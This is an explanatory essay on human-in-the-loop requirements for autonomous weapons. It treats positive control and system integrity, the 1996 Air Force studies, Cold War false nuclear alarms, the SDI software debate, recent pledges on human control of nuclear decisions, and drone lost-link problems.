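# Human-in-the-loop requirements for positive control and system integrity in autonomous military systems

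## The two reasons for a human in the loop, and what makes them more or less pressing

A human-in-the-loop rule requires an autonomous system to wait for a person's approval before it takes a given step. Armed forces apply such rules to unmanned aircraft, missile defences, guided weapons and software that proposes targets, usually requiring approval before a weapon is released. People defend the rule on moral and legal grounds, but it also has two practical purposes. The first is to keep positive control, which is the continuing ability of an authorised person to direct, redirect or stop a system so that it does what its commanders order and nothing else. The second is to protect system integrity, which means that the system works as designed, without fault, corruption or enemy interference.

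A commander might require human approval for every shot, let the system fire while someone watches, or send it out with no means of recalling it. How strict the requirement should be depends largely on how far the crew can justifiably trust the system's integrity and how likely the system is to meet an unexpected event, meaning a situation that its designers did not foresee or its tests did not cover.

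### In, on or out of which loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and registers the result. With a human in the loop ("man in the loop" in older military documents), the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the action.

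Some systems announce a target, count down, and fire unless the operator objects. Under these definitions, the human is on the loop, because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. It will fire even if the operator has looked away or their screen has frozen.

The phrase also means little unless its user names the action, because a combat aircraft runs separate loops for flight, target selection and weapon release at the same time. The pilot's role can differ between them. Glade (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, cites a description of the F-117, an American stealth attack aircraft, as able to fly a whole mission, from take-off to landing, with the pilot only consenting to weapon release. On that description, the pilot was on the loop for flight but in the loop for weapon release.

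Planners applied the same division to uncrewed aircraft. Clark, in an Air University paper on uninhabited combat aircraft, describes a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four operators each control four aircraft and a mission commander oversees them. The aircraft take off and fly to the target area automatically, while the operators concentrate on mission changes and weapon delivery. The Pentagon later used target selection to distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons.

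Engineers outside the armed forces use similar terms with a different emphasis. Nahavandi, in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, sorts autonomy into human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop classes, and calls a system autonomous if it can change its behaviour in response to unexpected conditions and events. This definition makes autonomy a way of coping with the unexpected, whereas the military argument for a human in the loop usually treats unexpected events as the reason to keep a person involved. The two views are compatible only if one asks how well a particular machine copes, and with which events.

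### Positive control and system integrity

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is ten minutes from a bridge it has orders to destroy when a friendly column reports that it is about to cross. The aircraft is working properly, but the order no longer makes sense, so the operator exercises positive control and turns the aircraft back. Now suppose the operator notices that the map puts the aircraft over a river while its camera shows a town. The order still stands, but the navigation is wrong, perhaps because a sensor has failed or the enemy is transmitting false satellite signals. In this case, the operator protects against a loss of integrity by withholding the weapon.

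A system can work perfectly and still be beyond human control. Glade observes that people lose control of an autonomous vehicle once they launch it. His examples include the German V-1 of the Second World War and the satellite-guided cruise missile, both of which carry out their tasks in a fixed sequence. Without a data link, such a missile in perfect working order will hit its target bridge even if a friendly column is on it. Conversely, an operator may have full control of an aircraft that obeys every instruction over a flawless link but computes its own position several hundred metres off, and so bombs the wrong place.

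The two purposes have different requirements. Positive control needs a link, a person with the authority to use it and enough time. An integrity check needs information that does not come from the part that may have failed. In the example, the operator caught the navigation error only because the camera provided independent information. An enemy can attack either. Jamming the link removes control but leaves the aircraft's own functions intact, while a decoy that fools the sensors corrupts the aircraft's information about its surroundings but leaves the link working. The two purposes also conflict somewhat, because every channel through which a person can override a system is another that an enemy can try to use.

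### The Air Force studies of 1996

*UAV Technologies and Combat Operations* (1996), a report by the United States Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, contains most of this account. The Air Force Chief of Staff asked the board in February of that year to look into unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) for combat. The board's terms of reference named cost and reliability among the chief reasons why decades of experiment had put so few unmanned aircraft into the combat force. The report was published that November, and its foreword presents it as the board's collective judgement, not the official position of the Air Force.

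In the chapter *Special Matters*, the board wrote of a "vital need to maintain positive control", which included operators' ability to step in quickly and regain control of an errant vehicle that was flying itself. Its main worry was collisions, because unmanned aircraft would share airspace with manned ones. It also thought that the key technology for positive control was onboard software able to replan a mission in real time, so better control would come partly from more automation.

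The board made the case about integrity in another chapter, *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, starting from the point that no one can anticipate everything that may happen during a flight. Malfunctions, new tasks, enemy actions and countermeasures, or friendly forces that stray into the area may all oblige the controller to replan or intervene. These examples cover both reasons for a human in the loop, since a malfunction is a matter of integrity and a new task is a matter of control. In both cases, the board's remedy was a person able to step in.

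Engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis to take the parts of a system one at a time and work out how each might fail and what would follow. The board next argued that they cannot do the same for multiple failures, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes prohibitive. A system with 1,000 parts, each of which can fail in one way, has 1,000 single failures to study. It also has 499,500 possible pairs and a little over 166 million possible groups of three, before anyone considers the order of the failures, the weather or enemy action. Most of those groups are surely harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the ones that are not.

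The board weighed this against human flexibility and inductive reasoning, which it thought no automatic system then foreseeable could match. It pointed to commercial aviation, nuclear power plants and oil refineries, where operators were still needed to make automation work. It concluded that trained and proficient pilots should staff the control stations and be able to intervene in both the mission and the flight, and that this approach should be reviewed as experience grew.

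The board made its judgment about the "foreseeable future" thirty years ago, based on the automatic systems of its day. The argument about combinations has aged better, because larger software has even more combinations to check. It shows that analysis will miss some failures, but not that a person will notice them, and the same chapter gives several reasons for doubt. The remote operator lacks many of the cues a pilot gets in the cockpit, may have little time, and may have become bored or overconfident. In the board's view, automation takes over the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones to people. It also moves human error to preflight planning and the remote control station without eliminating it.

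The arguments also support only a weaker requirement, that a person be able to intervene (a human on the loop). Approval before each action came up only for weapons. The board suggested that authority to release a lethal weapon might stay with the human in normal circumstances, but allowed that a system for hitting ballistic missiles in their boost phase, just after launch, might have to act on its own authority because a person could not respond in time.

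The evidence for this was thin, as the board more or less admitted, and much of its information on UAVs was anecdotal. It found that designers had given the human's role little systematic thought. DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, was to be automatic from taxiing onward, while the Predator needed a person to control takeoff and landing manually. Both choices rested on the assumptions of designers and other decision-makers. An Air Force audit of June 1994 had found that only 3 of 110 programmes complied with the Pentagon's directive on fitting systems to their human users. The board wanted to use data from simulations to decide which functions to automate.

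In the same year, planners at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama proposed a much more ambitious aircraft. StrikeStar 2025, as Clark summarises it, would have a combat radius of 8,000 miles and stay over a region for up to several days, keeping an adversary under constant threat of attack. In command-directed mode, it would circle in a programmed orbit until a control centre sent it a target. In autonomous mode, it would either attack a preassigned target or use its own sensors to find and attack targets within a designated area called a "kill box". In both modes, it would stay until somebody recalled it or until fuel or weapons ran low.

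The kill box shows why it matters which loop "human in the loop" refers to. People would choose the area and could order the aircraft home, so they would keep some positive control over where it was, but they would have no part in choosing each target. An aircraft that loiters for days also meets more unforeseen situations than one that flies straight to a fixed point and back, so the concept called for the loosest human role where the board's first argument is strongest.

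Later writers kept the argument but made it more conditional. Glade, a test pilot, reported that tests of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, had again shown that completely autonomous operation creates unexpected situations. He thought autonomous vehicles were well suited to targets whose position is precisely known, and less suited to hunting mobile ones. He illustrated what a rule-based system would have to sort out with the 1991 Gulf War, in which about 2,600 allied aircraft of at least 41 types flew against some 950 Iraqi aircraft of 17 types. At least 6 of the Iraqi types shared features with allied ones. *The Problematic Nexus*, an Air University paper on unmanned combat aircraft and the law of armed conflict, has a recommendation headed "Keep the Man-in-the-Loop, For Now". According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018), the engineer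 Mary Cummings held that humans must be in the loop where uncertainty is likely, and described a company's approach that gave the dull work to a robot and brought the person in when uncertainty was greatest.

A rival answer is to build the control in beforehand. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power think tank, argues that responsible design and suitable control measures would let autonomous weapons comply with the laws of armed conflict and even improve on present practice. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* also puts design first, and calls for enough rigour to prevent mishaps or reduce their risk. The dispute is over how much danger remains after good design, and whether a person removes enough of it to be worth the trouble. Nobody in the 1996 studies would have objected to good design itself.

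### A model with invented numbers

A small illustrative model helps distinguish these quantities. It does not come from any of the works above, and its numbers are made up.

Let f be the chance that a fault in the system produces a wrong action in a given engagement, such as an attack on a friendly vehicle. Let u be the chance that the engagement contains an unexpected event, and m the chance that the system responds wrongly to such an event. If these chances are all small, the chance of a wrong action is about f + u × m. If a person checks each action and catches a share d of the wrong ones, the remaining chance is (1 − d) × (f + u × m).

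Suppose a fault causes a wrong action in one engagement in a thousand (f = 0.001), an unexpected event occurs in one in fifty (u = 0.02), and the system mishandles half of those events (m = 0.5). The chance of a wrong action is then 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011. If unexpected events were a hundred times rarer (u = 0.0002) and everything else stayed the same, the chance would be 0.0011.

| Wrong actions in 1,000 engagements | No human | Human catches 70% | Human catches 20% |
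| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected events common (u = 0.02) | 11 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Unexpected events rare (u = 0.0002) | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

An attentive checker prevents nearly eight wrong actions per thousand in the first setting and fewer than one in the second. A poor checker in the first setting prevents about two, leaving far more wrong actions than the machine produces unchecked in the second. This is a reason to consider the environment before the human. The difference between the two checkers also shows the danger of a low d, which falls when operators accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

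The person's main job also depends on how common surprises are. Where they are common, they cause ten of the eleven wrong actions, so the job is mainly to judge the situation. Halving the fault rate would prevent half a wrong action per thousand, while halving m would prevent five. A checker who is good only at spotting broken equipment therefore adds little. One who catches 90 percent of faults but only 20 percent of mishandled surprises still lets about 8.1 wrong actions through. Where surprises are rare, faults cause 1 of the 1.1 wrong actions, and the job is mostly to check integrity.

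Misplaced trust matters most where surprises are rare. Suppose the crew believes that f is 0.001 when it is really 0.01. Where surprises are common, the true number of wrong actions per thousand is 20 instead of the expected 11, which is bad but less than double. Where surprises are rare, it is 10.1 instead of 1.1, about nine times as many. A force that drops the human check because the environment is predictable is therefore relying almost entirely on its estimate of f.

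Positive control fits the model a little awkwardly, because a change of orders is not a failure of the machine. But one can count it as an unexpected event, and m then depends on the communications link. For that event, m is near zero if the system receives the recall and obeys it, and 1 if the system is out of reach, because even a system with good software will then continue to follow a withdrawn order.

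Of these quantities, u is the hardest to estimate. Engineers can estimate f by running the system many times under conditions they have thought of, but unexpected events are by definition the conditions they left out. The board noted that an intelligent enemy would be trying to thwart the mission. An enemy who discovers a situation that the system mishandles will create it on purpose, which raises u. If u rises from 0.02 to 0.2, wrong actions increase from 11 per thousand to about 101.

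### What the check costs

A person who stops wrong actions will also stop some right ones. Suppose the checker wrongly halts 2 percent of right actions. With common surprises, about 989 of the 1,000 engagements would have been right, so the check blocks roughly 20 right actions and, at d = 0.7, prevents 7.7 wrong ones. The check is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a missed right one. Few people would dispute that an attack on civilians or on one's own side meets that threshold. With rare surprises, the check still blocks about 20 right actions but prevents only 0.77 wrong ones, so a wrong action has to be some 26 times as harmful for the check to be worthwhile. With the poor checker, the two ratios rise to about 9 and 91.

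People who agree on these ratios, and on every other number in the model, may still want different rules because they have different situations in mind. Someone thinking of a strike on a building, which can usually wait a day, will readily accept a ratio of 26. Someone thinking of a ship's last defence against an incoming missile will not, because missing a right action may sink the ship.

Human approval also causes delay. A minute's delay matters little when the target is a fixed installation, but in the board's example of boost-phase interception, the opportunity may be over before a person has understood the display. If the check takes longer than the opportunity lasts, it blocks all the actions, the 989 right ones as well as the 11 wrong ones. The designer can then have a person decide in advance when to switch the system on and what it may attack, or put the human on the loop, which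 helps only if the person can recognise and stop a wrong action within the same short time.

Operators also cost money, which is why the DARPA concept gave each of them four aircraft. This tends to reduce d, because an operator watching four aircraft can give each only a quarter of their attention, and the most difficult moments may well coincide.

### Faults that arrive together

The main weakness of the model is that it assumes the thousand engagements are independent. Identical units run identical software, so they share the same defects and will mishandle the same events in the same way. An average of 11 wrong actions per thousand could mean a steady scatter of isolated errors, or it could mean ninety campaigns without an error and a ninety-first in which all thousand engagements go wrong. No commander would regard these as the same risk. In the second case, a force that had fought only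 a few campaigns would probably have seen no errors and would trust the system completely.

The share of wrong actions the human catches, d, also depends on the kind of error the machine makes. The operator sees the battle mostly through the system's own sensors and displays. Glade points out that a remote operator lacks the attitude, vibration and sound cues that would alert a pilot on board to a problem. When a decoy deceives the sensors, the display is wrong too, and an operator who approves the shot does so in good faith. An operator who catches 70 percent of wrong actions on average may catch nearly all the obvious ones but hardly any of those caused by deceived sensors, which matter most.

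Shared faults give a human one advantage that does not show up in the averages, because a pattern is easier to recognise than a single error. If a thousand engagements would fail in the same way and somebody understands what is happening after the first 20, one order to stop the whole fleet prevents the other 980. Checking single shots at d = 0.7 would prevent far fewer failures. Stopping the fleet in time requires a link to every unit, an operator with some source of information besides the units themselves, and somebody with the authority to halt a fleet on the evidence of 20 cases. The engagements must also be spread over time, because if every unit fires within the same minute, the pattern becomes clear only after the last shot.

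## Nuclear launch and missile defence in the Cold War and now

Nuclear forces and missile defences depend on the same satellites and radars for warning of an attack, and both have about half an hour to respond to an intercontinental missile. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept people in the loop for nuclear launch, while the planners of American missile defence in the 1980s accepted that computers would have to choose each shot. The difference comes from how much harm a mistaken action would do and how long a person has to spot the mistake.

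### Always when ordered, never otherwise

A nuclear force should fire whenever an authorised commander orders it to, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most precautions against an unauthorised launch also make an authorised one slower or less certain. Some specialists use "positive control" only for the "always" requirement and "negative control" for the "never" requirement. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, used "positive control" for a procedure that served both. On warning of an attack, its bombers could take off and fly to a set point short of Soviet territory. They turned back there unless the crew received a valid order to continue, so a radio failure would also make them turn back.

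Positive control over a ballistic missile ends at launch because nobody can call it back, so every safeguard has to come before then.

One safeguard is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until somebody enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after a few wrong tries. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, where allied troops or a thief might otherwise have obtained a usable bomb. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this. If Blair was right, the command gave up most of the lock's protection to make a launch slightly more certain.

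The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, a second launch centre must also send a matching command before any missile can launch.

Crews also check that the order is authentic. An American president who wants to use nuclear weapons identifies himself to the Pentagon's command centre with codes from a card he carries. The centre then sends a coded message to the crews, who compare it with codes from a locked safe. The two-person rule does not apply to the president, since no law requires a second official to agree with him.

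Locks, keys and codes can establish that an order is genuine, but not that the president had a good reason to give it. An order based on a false report of an attack would pass all these checks. Preventing such an order depends on the integrity of the warning system and on the people who interpret its data.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), at the Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. Officers at NORAD checked with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a launch, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. The sensors had worked throughout, but data from a test scenario simulating an attack had got into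 the computers that handled live warnings.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed an attack from submarines. Bomber crews had started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes (about three, according to press accounts at the time), partly because the displays matched neither each other nor the sensor data.

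Engineers left the equipment running to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false alarm. They traced both alarms to a failed chip, worth less than a dollar, in the device that sent NORAD's data to the other command posts. NORAD tested those lines by continually sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

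Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Specialists watching the satellite's optical picture could see no missile. Ground radars could not yet check the warning, because missiles from America would take roughly a quarter of an hour to rise above their horizon. Petrov distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The radars later detected no missiles, which confirmed his report. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The account of Petrov's reasoning rests largely on interviews he gave years later, in which he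 put the odds that he was right at about even.

The two American alarms resulted from integrity failures in fairly ordinary equipment. The officers could detect these failures because the sensor sites gave them information that had not passed through the faulty part. In 1983 the satellite responded to a situation that its designers had not foreseen, and for several minutes Petrov had little independent evidence. He relied on an idea of how a war would start. The Air Force's scientific advisers later cited this kind of inductive reasoning as their reason for keeping people involved.

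Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American alarms, counted 147 false indications in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack, or about 98 a year. If a surprise attack had a one in a hundred chance of happening in any given year, which is surely too high, there would be 9,800 false indications for every real one. If a second sensor always detected a real attack and wrongly agreed with a false indication once in a thousand times, the chance that an attack was real when both agreed would still be only about 9 percent.

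The one-in-a-hundred and one-in-a-thousand figures are invented, and the calculation treats all indications alike, although most of the 147 were much weaker evidence of an attack than a screen full of missiles. A rule requiring launch on a sensor reading would still eventually have caused a mistaken launch.

The human record supports only limited conclusions. These officers all judged correctly, but if one of them had helped to start a nuclear war, few people would have survived to record it. The American alarms also came in peacetime, when the officers had good reason to doubt an attack. Petrov had less reason for doubt, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks before. Officers would have found the same warnings more believable in a worse crisis.

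### Why a missile defence cannot wait for each approval

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research whether satellites, interceptors and computers could stop a Soviet missile attack. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are burning. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by computing specialists for the programme's managers, explains that the missile is then large, fragile and easy to detect, and still carries all of its roughly ten warheads. Afterwards the warheads and any decoys spend 20 to 30 minutes in space on separate paths. The last chance to intercept the warheads, after they re-enter the atmosphere, may last as little as 40 seconds.

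The boost phase lasts four or five minutes according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a defence of the programme from a conservative think tank, and three to five according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. If 1,000 missiles are launched together, and detection and the interceptors' flight take up half of a four-minute boost phase, one person would have to approve more than eight shots a second. Eighty-four officers working in parallel could approve them all if each spent ten seconds on a missile. But in ten seconds an officer could do little except agree with the screen, and all 84 screens would draw on the same sensors.

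A single decision to fire on the whole attack is more practical, but it faces the same time limit. Officers needed about six minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. A defence that waited that long for a check would miss the entire boost phase of a real attack.

Accidentally launching a missile interceptor, however, would do less harm than accidentally launching a nuclear weapon. The Heritage Foundation argues that interceptors fired from space by accident would burn up in the atmosphere because they have no heat shields, which would protect people on the ground. Brilliant Pebbles, the design favoured at the time, was a swarm of small satellites that would carry no explosives and would destroy missiles by hitting them. But a weapon that can destroy a rising missile can probably also destroy a rising spacecraft, and Soviet leaders might have mistaken the loss of a crew or a warning satellite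 for the start of a war.

Delay also does less harm in nuclear launch than in missile defence, which must intercept warheads before they land. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait for an attack to land and still retaliate, so it can take a few more minutes to check. The pressure to hurry comes from missiles in silos, which the country may lose if it waits.

### The dispute over the software

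David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, resigned from the Eastport Study Group in 1985 and published his reasons. He argued that nobody could have good grounds for trusting SDI software, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail.

An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can usually trust it under the loads in between, because a small change in load has a small effect. In software, one different digit can send a program down a path that nobody has tried. Programmers make large systems reliable mostly by using them and correcting the errors that turn up. SDI software would get its first realistic use in a nuclear war, against an attack the enemy had designed to defeat it, and nobody could correct the program before the battle ended.

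Reginald Adams, an Air Force captain, reviewed the debate in his 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. He writes that the system might have to deal with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes, which would leave almost no time for human correction. As an example of how large systems fail near their limits, he cites the American military's worldwide command network, which passed messages well enough in routine use but slowed badly in one exercise when more regional centres joined it. Repairs can also introduce new errors, and analysts put the chance of this at 5 to 50 percent for each known error removed.

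Parnas argued that even perfect software would not achieve Reagan's aim. The United States would keep its nuclear missiles because it could not know that the software was perfect, and the Soviet Union would build more of its own in case the software worked.

The rest of the panel accepted much of this. It thought software was developing against "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and it called battle management and communications the paramount problem in strategic defence. But it concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology achievable within several years, provided that designers changed the order of work. The panel thought they should first look for an architecture that made the software simple, rather than choose the sensors and weapons and then write software to control them. If the weapons needed little coordination, each could run a smaller program,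 the loss of one would matter less, and engineers could test a small part of the defence and infer how the whole would perform. This would waste some interceptors, because two might chase the same missile. According to the Heritage Foundation, a preliminary analysis by the panel found that a defence with no coordination would need only 20 percent more weapons.

Congress took the question to its Office of Technology Assessment. The advisory panel for the Office's report, *SDI* (1988), included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had compiled the Eastport report. The Office expected dependable software to be a "formidable challenge" because it would be hard to test realistically. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and much modification. The Office therefore saw a probability large enough to take seriously that the defence would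 fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90 percent or more of the system's performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary.

The Heritage Foundation rightly noted that a significant probability is not the same as a likelihood, and that press reports had confused the two. It also complained that the critics were judging a system that did not exist and assuming it would have a single huge central program. It reported that, with decentralised control, battle management would need 4 to 6 million of the whole defence's 20 to 40 million lines of code. Brilliant Pebbles might need only about 700,000. The Navy's Aegis air defence system already used about 16 million lines, and the computers at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain used more than 46 million.

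The last comparison counts against the argument, because the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from computers at that headquarters. Those systems had been in use for years, yet people still needed several minutes to notice that the warnings were wrong.

Decentralising the defence makes catastrophic failure very unlikely if interceptors fail independently. If each of 1,000 interceptors has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that fewer than 100 work is practically zero. But identical interceptors also share their program's defects, so a 10 percent chance that the battle triggers a disabling defect is a 10 percent chance of having no defence. A test of 50 interceptors would miss such a defect unless it happened to trigger it. The panel's inference from the part to the whole is therefore valid only for independent faults.

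The dispute then depends on whether simulation can uncover the shared faults. The Heritage Foundation thought it could, because a program cannot distinguish simulated inputs from real ones. That is true, but a simulated attack contains only what its designers thought of. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of six F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii towards Japan in 2007, whose computers crashed when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation, fuel data and much of their communications, and followed their refuelling tankers home in clear weather. Engineers had a correction within 48 hours, but a missile defence would have to work without one. Field tests are also easier than combat. American crews typically knew to within several hours when a test missile would come, whereas crews at war may have to keep watch for weeks, as Patriot air defence batteries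 did in the 1991 Gulf War.

Heritage's fairest objection was that the critics applied a double standard, since nobody has tested a full nuclear attack either, yet governments rely on their missiles for deterrence. But deterrence can tolerate much more unreliability than a defence meant to protect cities. An enemy will fear even a small fraction of the warheads, while a single warhead that gets through a defence can destroy a city.

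How reliable the software must be therefore depends largely on what the defence is for. According to Adams, Parnas measured SDI against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, thought any progress towards missile defence a major accomplishment. The Eastport Study Group expected early deployments to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, not to be nearly perfect. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a first-phase system might stop anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them. The software might have been good enough for that purpose, since a Soviet planner could not count on its failing. The case for relying on it to protect the population was much weaker, and Parnas's argument against doing so still holds.

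### What people would decide, and when

Parnas proposed no human role that would make the system work. A person cannot repair a large program in half an hour, and a commander's order to fire does not improve the defence's aim.

The Eastport architecture moved most decisions to lower levels. According to the Heritage Foundation, small battle groups of sensors and weapons would each defend a sector, choose and fire at their own targets, and send a summary to the level above. In this account, senior commanders would direct the overall battle and have no part in individual shots.

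Heritage was more explicit about the human role, reporting that the Pentagon was designing SDI to a "man-in-the-loop requirement". A human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire and could override the computers to shut it down. The commander would be in the loop for the start of the battle and on the loop for every shot after that. Heritage did not explain how the commander could confirm an attack and give the order while leaving the interceptors enough time within the four or five minutes.

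Enabling the defence in advance would ease that problem. In a crisis, commanders could switch it from standby to automatic fire before anyone had launched a missile, and switch it off when the danger had passed. They would then have hours or days to decide, and could draw on diplomacy and intelligence as well as a warning screen. They could judge whether the general danger justified the risk of a mistaken shot, but not whether a particular flash was a missile. A reflection like the one in 1983 might therefore set off the defence during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

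The Soviet Union used a similar arrangement for retaliation. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, in service from the mid-1980s, that would allow a response even if an attack had killed the leadership. The high command would enable it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who would take the final step. By these accounts, the designers considered making the launch fully automatic, but the military leadership refused.

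The Air Force's advisers wrote in 1996 that a boost-phase defence might have to fire without human approval. In about 2014, the Federation of American Scientists considered boost-phase interception impractical for the foreseeable future. In January 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield that would include space-based boost-phase interceptors, which reopened the question of whether such a defence would have to fire autonomously.

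### Present pledges on nuclear weapons

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise to include a human in "informing" the decision is important because the failures of 1979 and 1980 were in how information was supplied. If the pledge covered only the launch decision, a machine could assemble all the information about an attack and leave a person only to approve the response.

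Congress put a related statement into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, making it United States policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The law is more durable than a posture review, which a new administration can replace, but it is fairly weak because it is a statement of what should happen and carries no penalty.

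In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) notes that China's official summary echoed the point. The statement set up no inspections or further talks and did not mention the systems that supply information for the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

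Other governments asked for more in December 2025, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that they objected to its language as vague.

In the autumn of 2026, before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, negotiators from the three largest nuclear powers, China, the United States and Russia, considered a joint commitment to human control over nuclear use, according to Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Russia had not publicly joined the understanding between China and the United States. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* attributes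 Moscow's caution to a wish to keep its freedom of action.

Press accounts of the three presidents' 19 November declaration mention no such pledge. The presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no time frame. News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) lists further commitments on United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but nothing on AI.

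Trump and Xi reached their own understanding, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the Xinhua news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

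Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons but requires less of the person. In 2024 the two governments spoke of human control over a decision, but a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Heritage's 1989 commander, who would open fire once and leave every shot to the computers, would satisfy Bessent's wording. Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. VOA quotes a similar concern from Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

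## Unmanned aircraft that lost their data link

An operator should be able to redirect an unmanned aircraft until it lands, unlike a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch. This depends on a data connection, which can break while the aircraft is still able to fly. Engineers call this a lost link. Until the connection returns, the aircraft follows instructions stored on board, and the operator cannot change them or stop the aircraft. The operator no longer has positive control, so safety depends on the integrity of the onboard software.

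### The chain from operator to aircraft

The operator works at a ground control station, which converts stick movements and typed instructions into digital commands. A radio uplink carries the commands to the aircraft, and a return link brings back pictures, position and engine readings. Near the airfield, the signals travel directly between antennas on the ground and the aircraft. Beyond the horizon, they usually go through a satellite some 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Sending a command and receiving the picture that shows its effect then requires the signals to travel a total of about 144,000 kilometres, which takes half a second at the speed of light. The equipment adds further delay.

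Landing with that delay is difficult, so a crew near the runway normally handles take-off and landing over the direct link, while another crew flies the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes a mission in the Middle East by an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. One crew launched it in Africa, and another controlled it from Ohio during the mission.

The last part of the chain is the autopilot, an onboard computer that moves the control surfaces, keeps the aircraft stable and steers it along a route. It can fly the aircraft without the rest of the chain. The operator's commands reach the control surfaces through the autopilot, so the operator can do very little without it.

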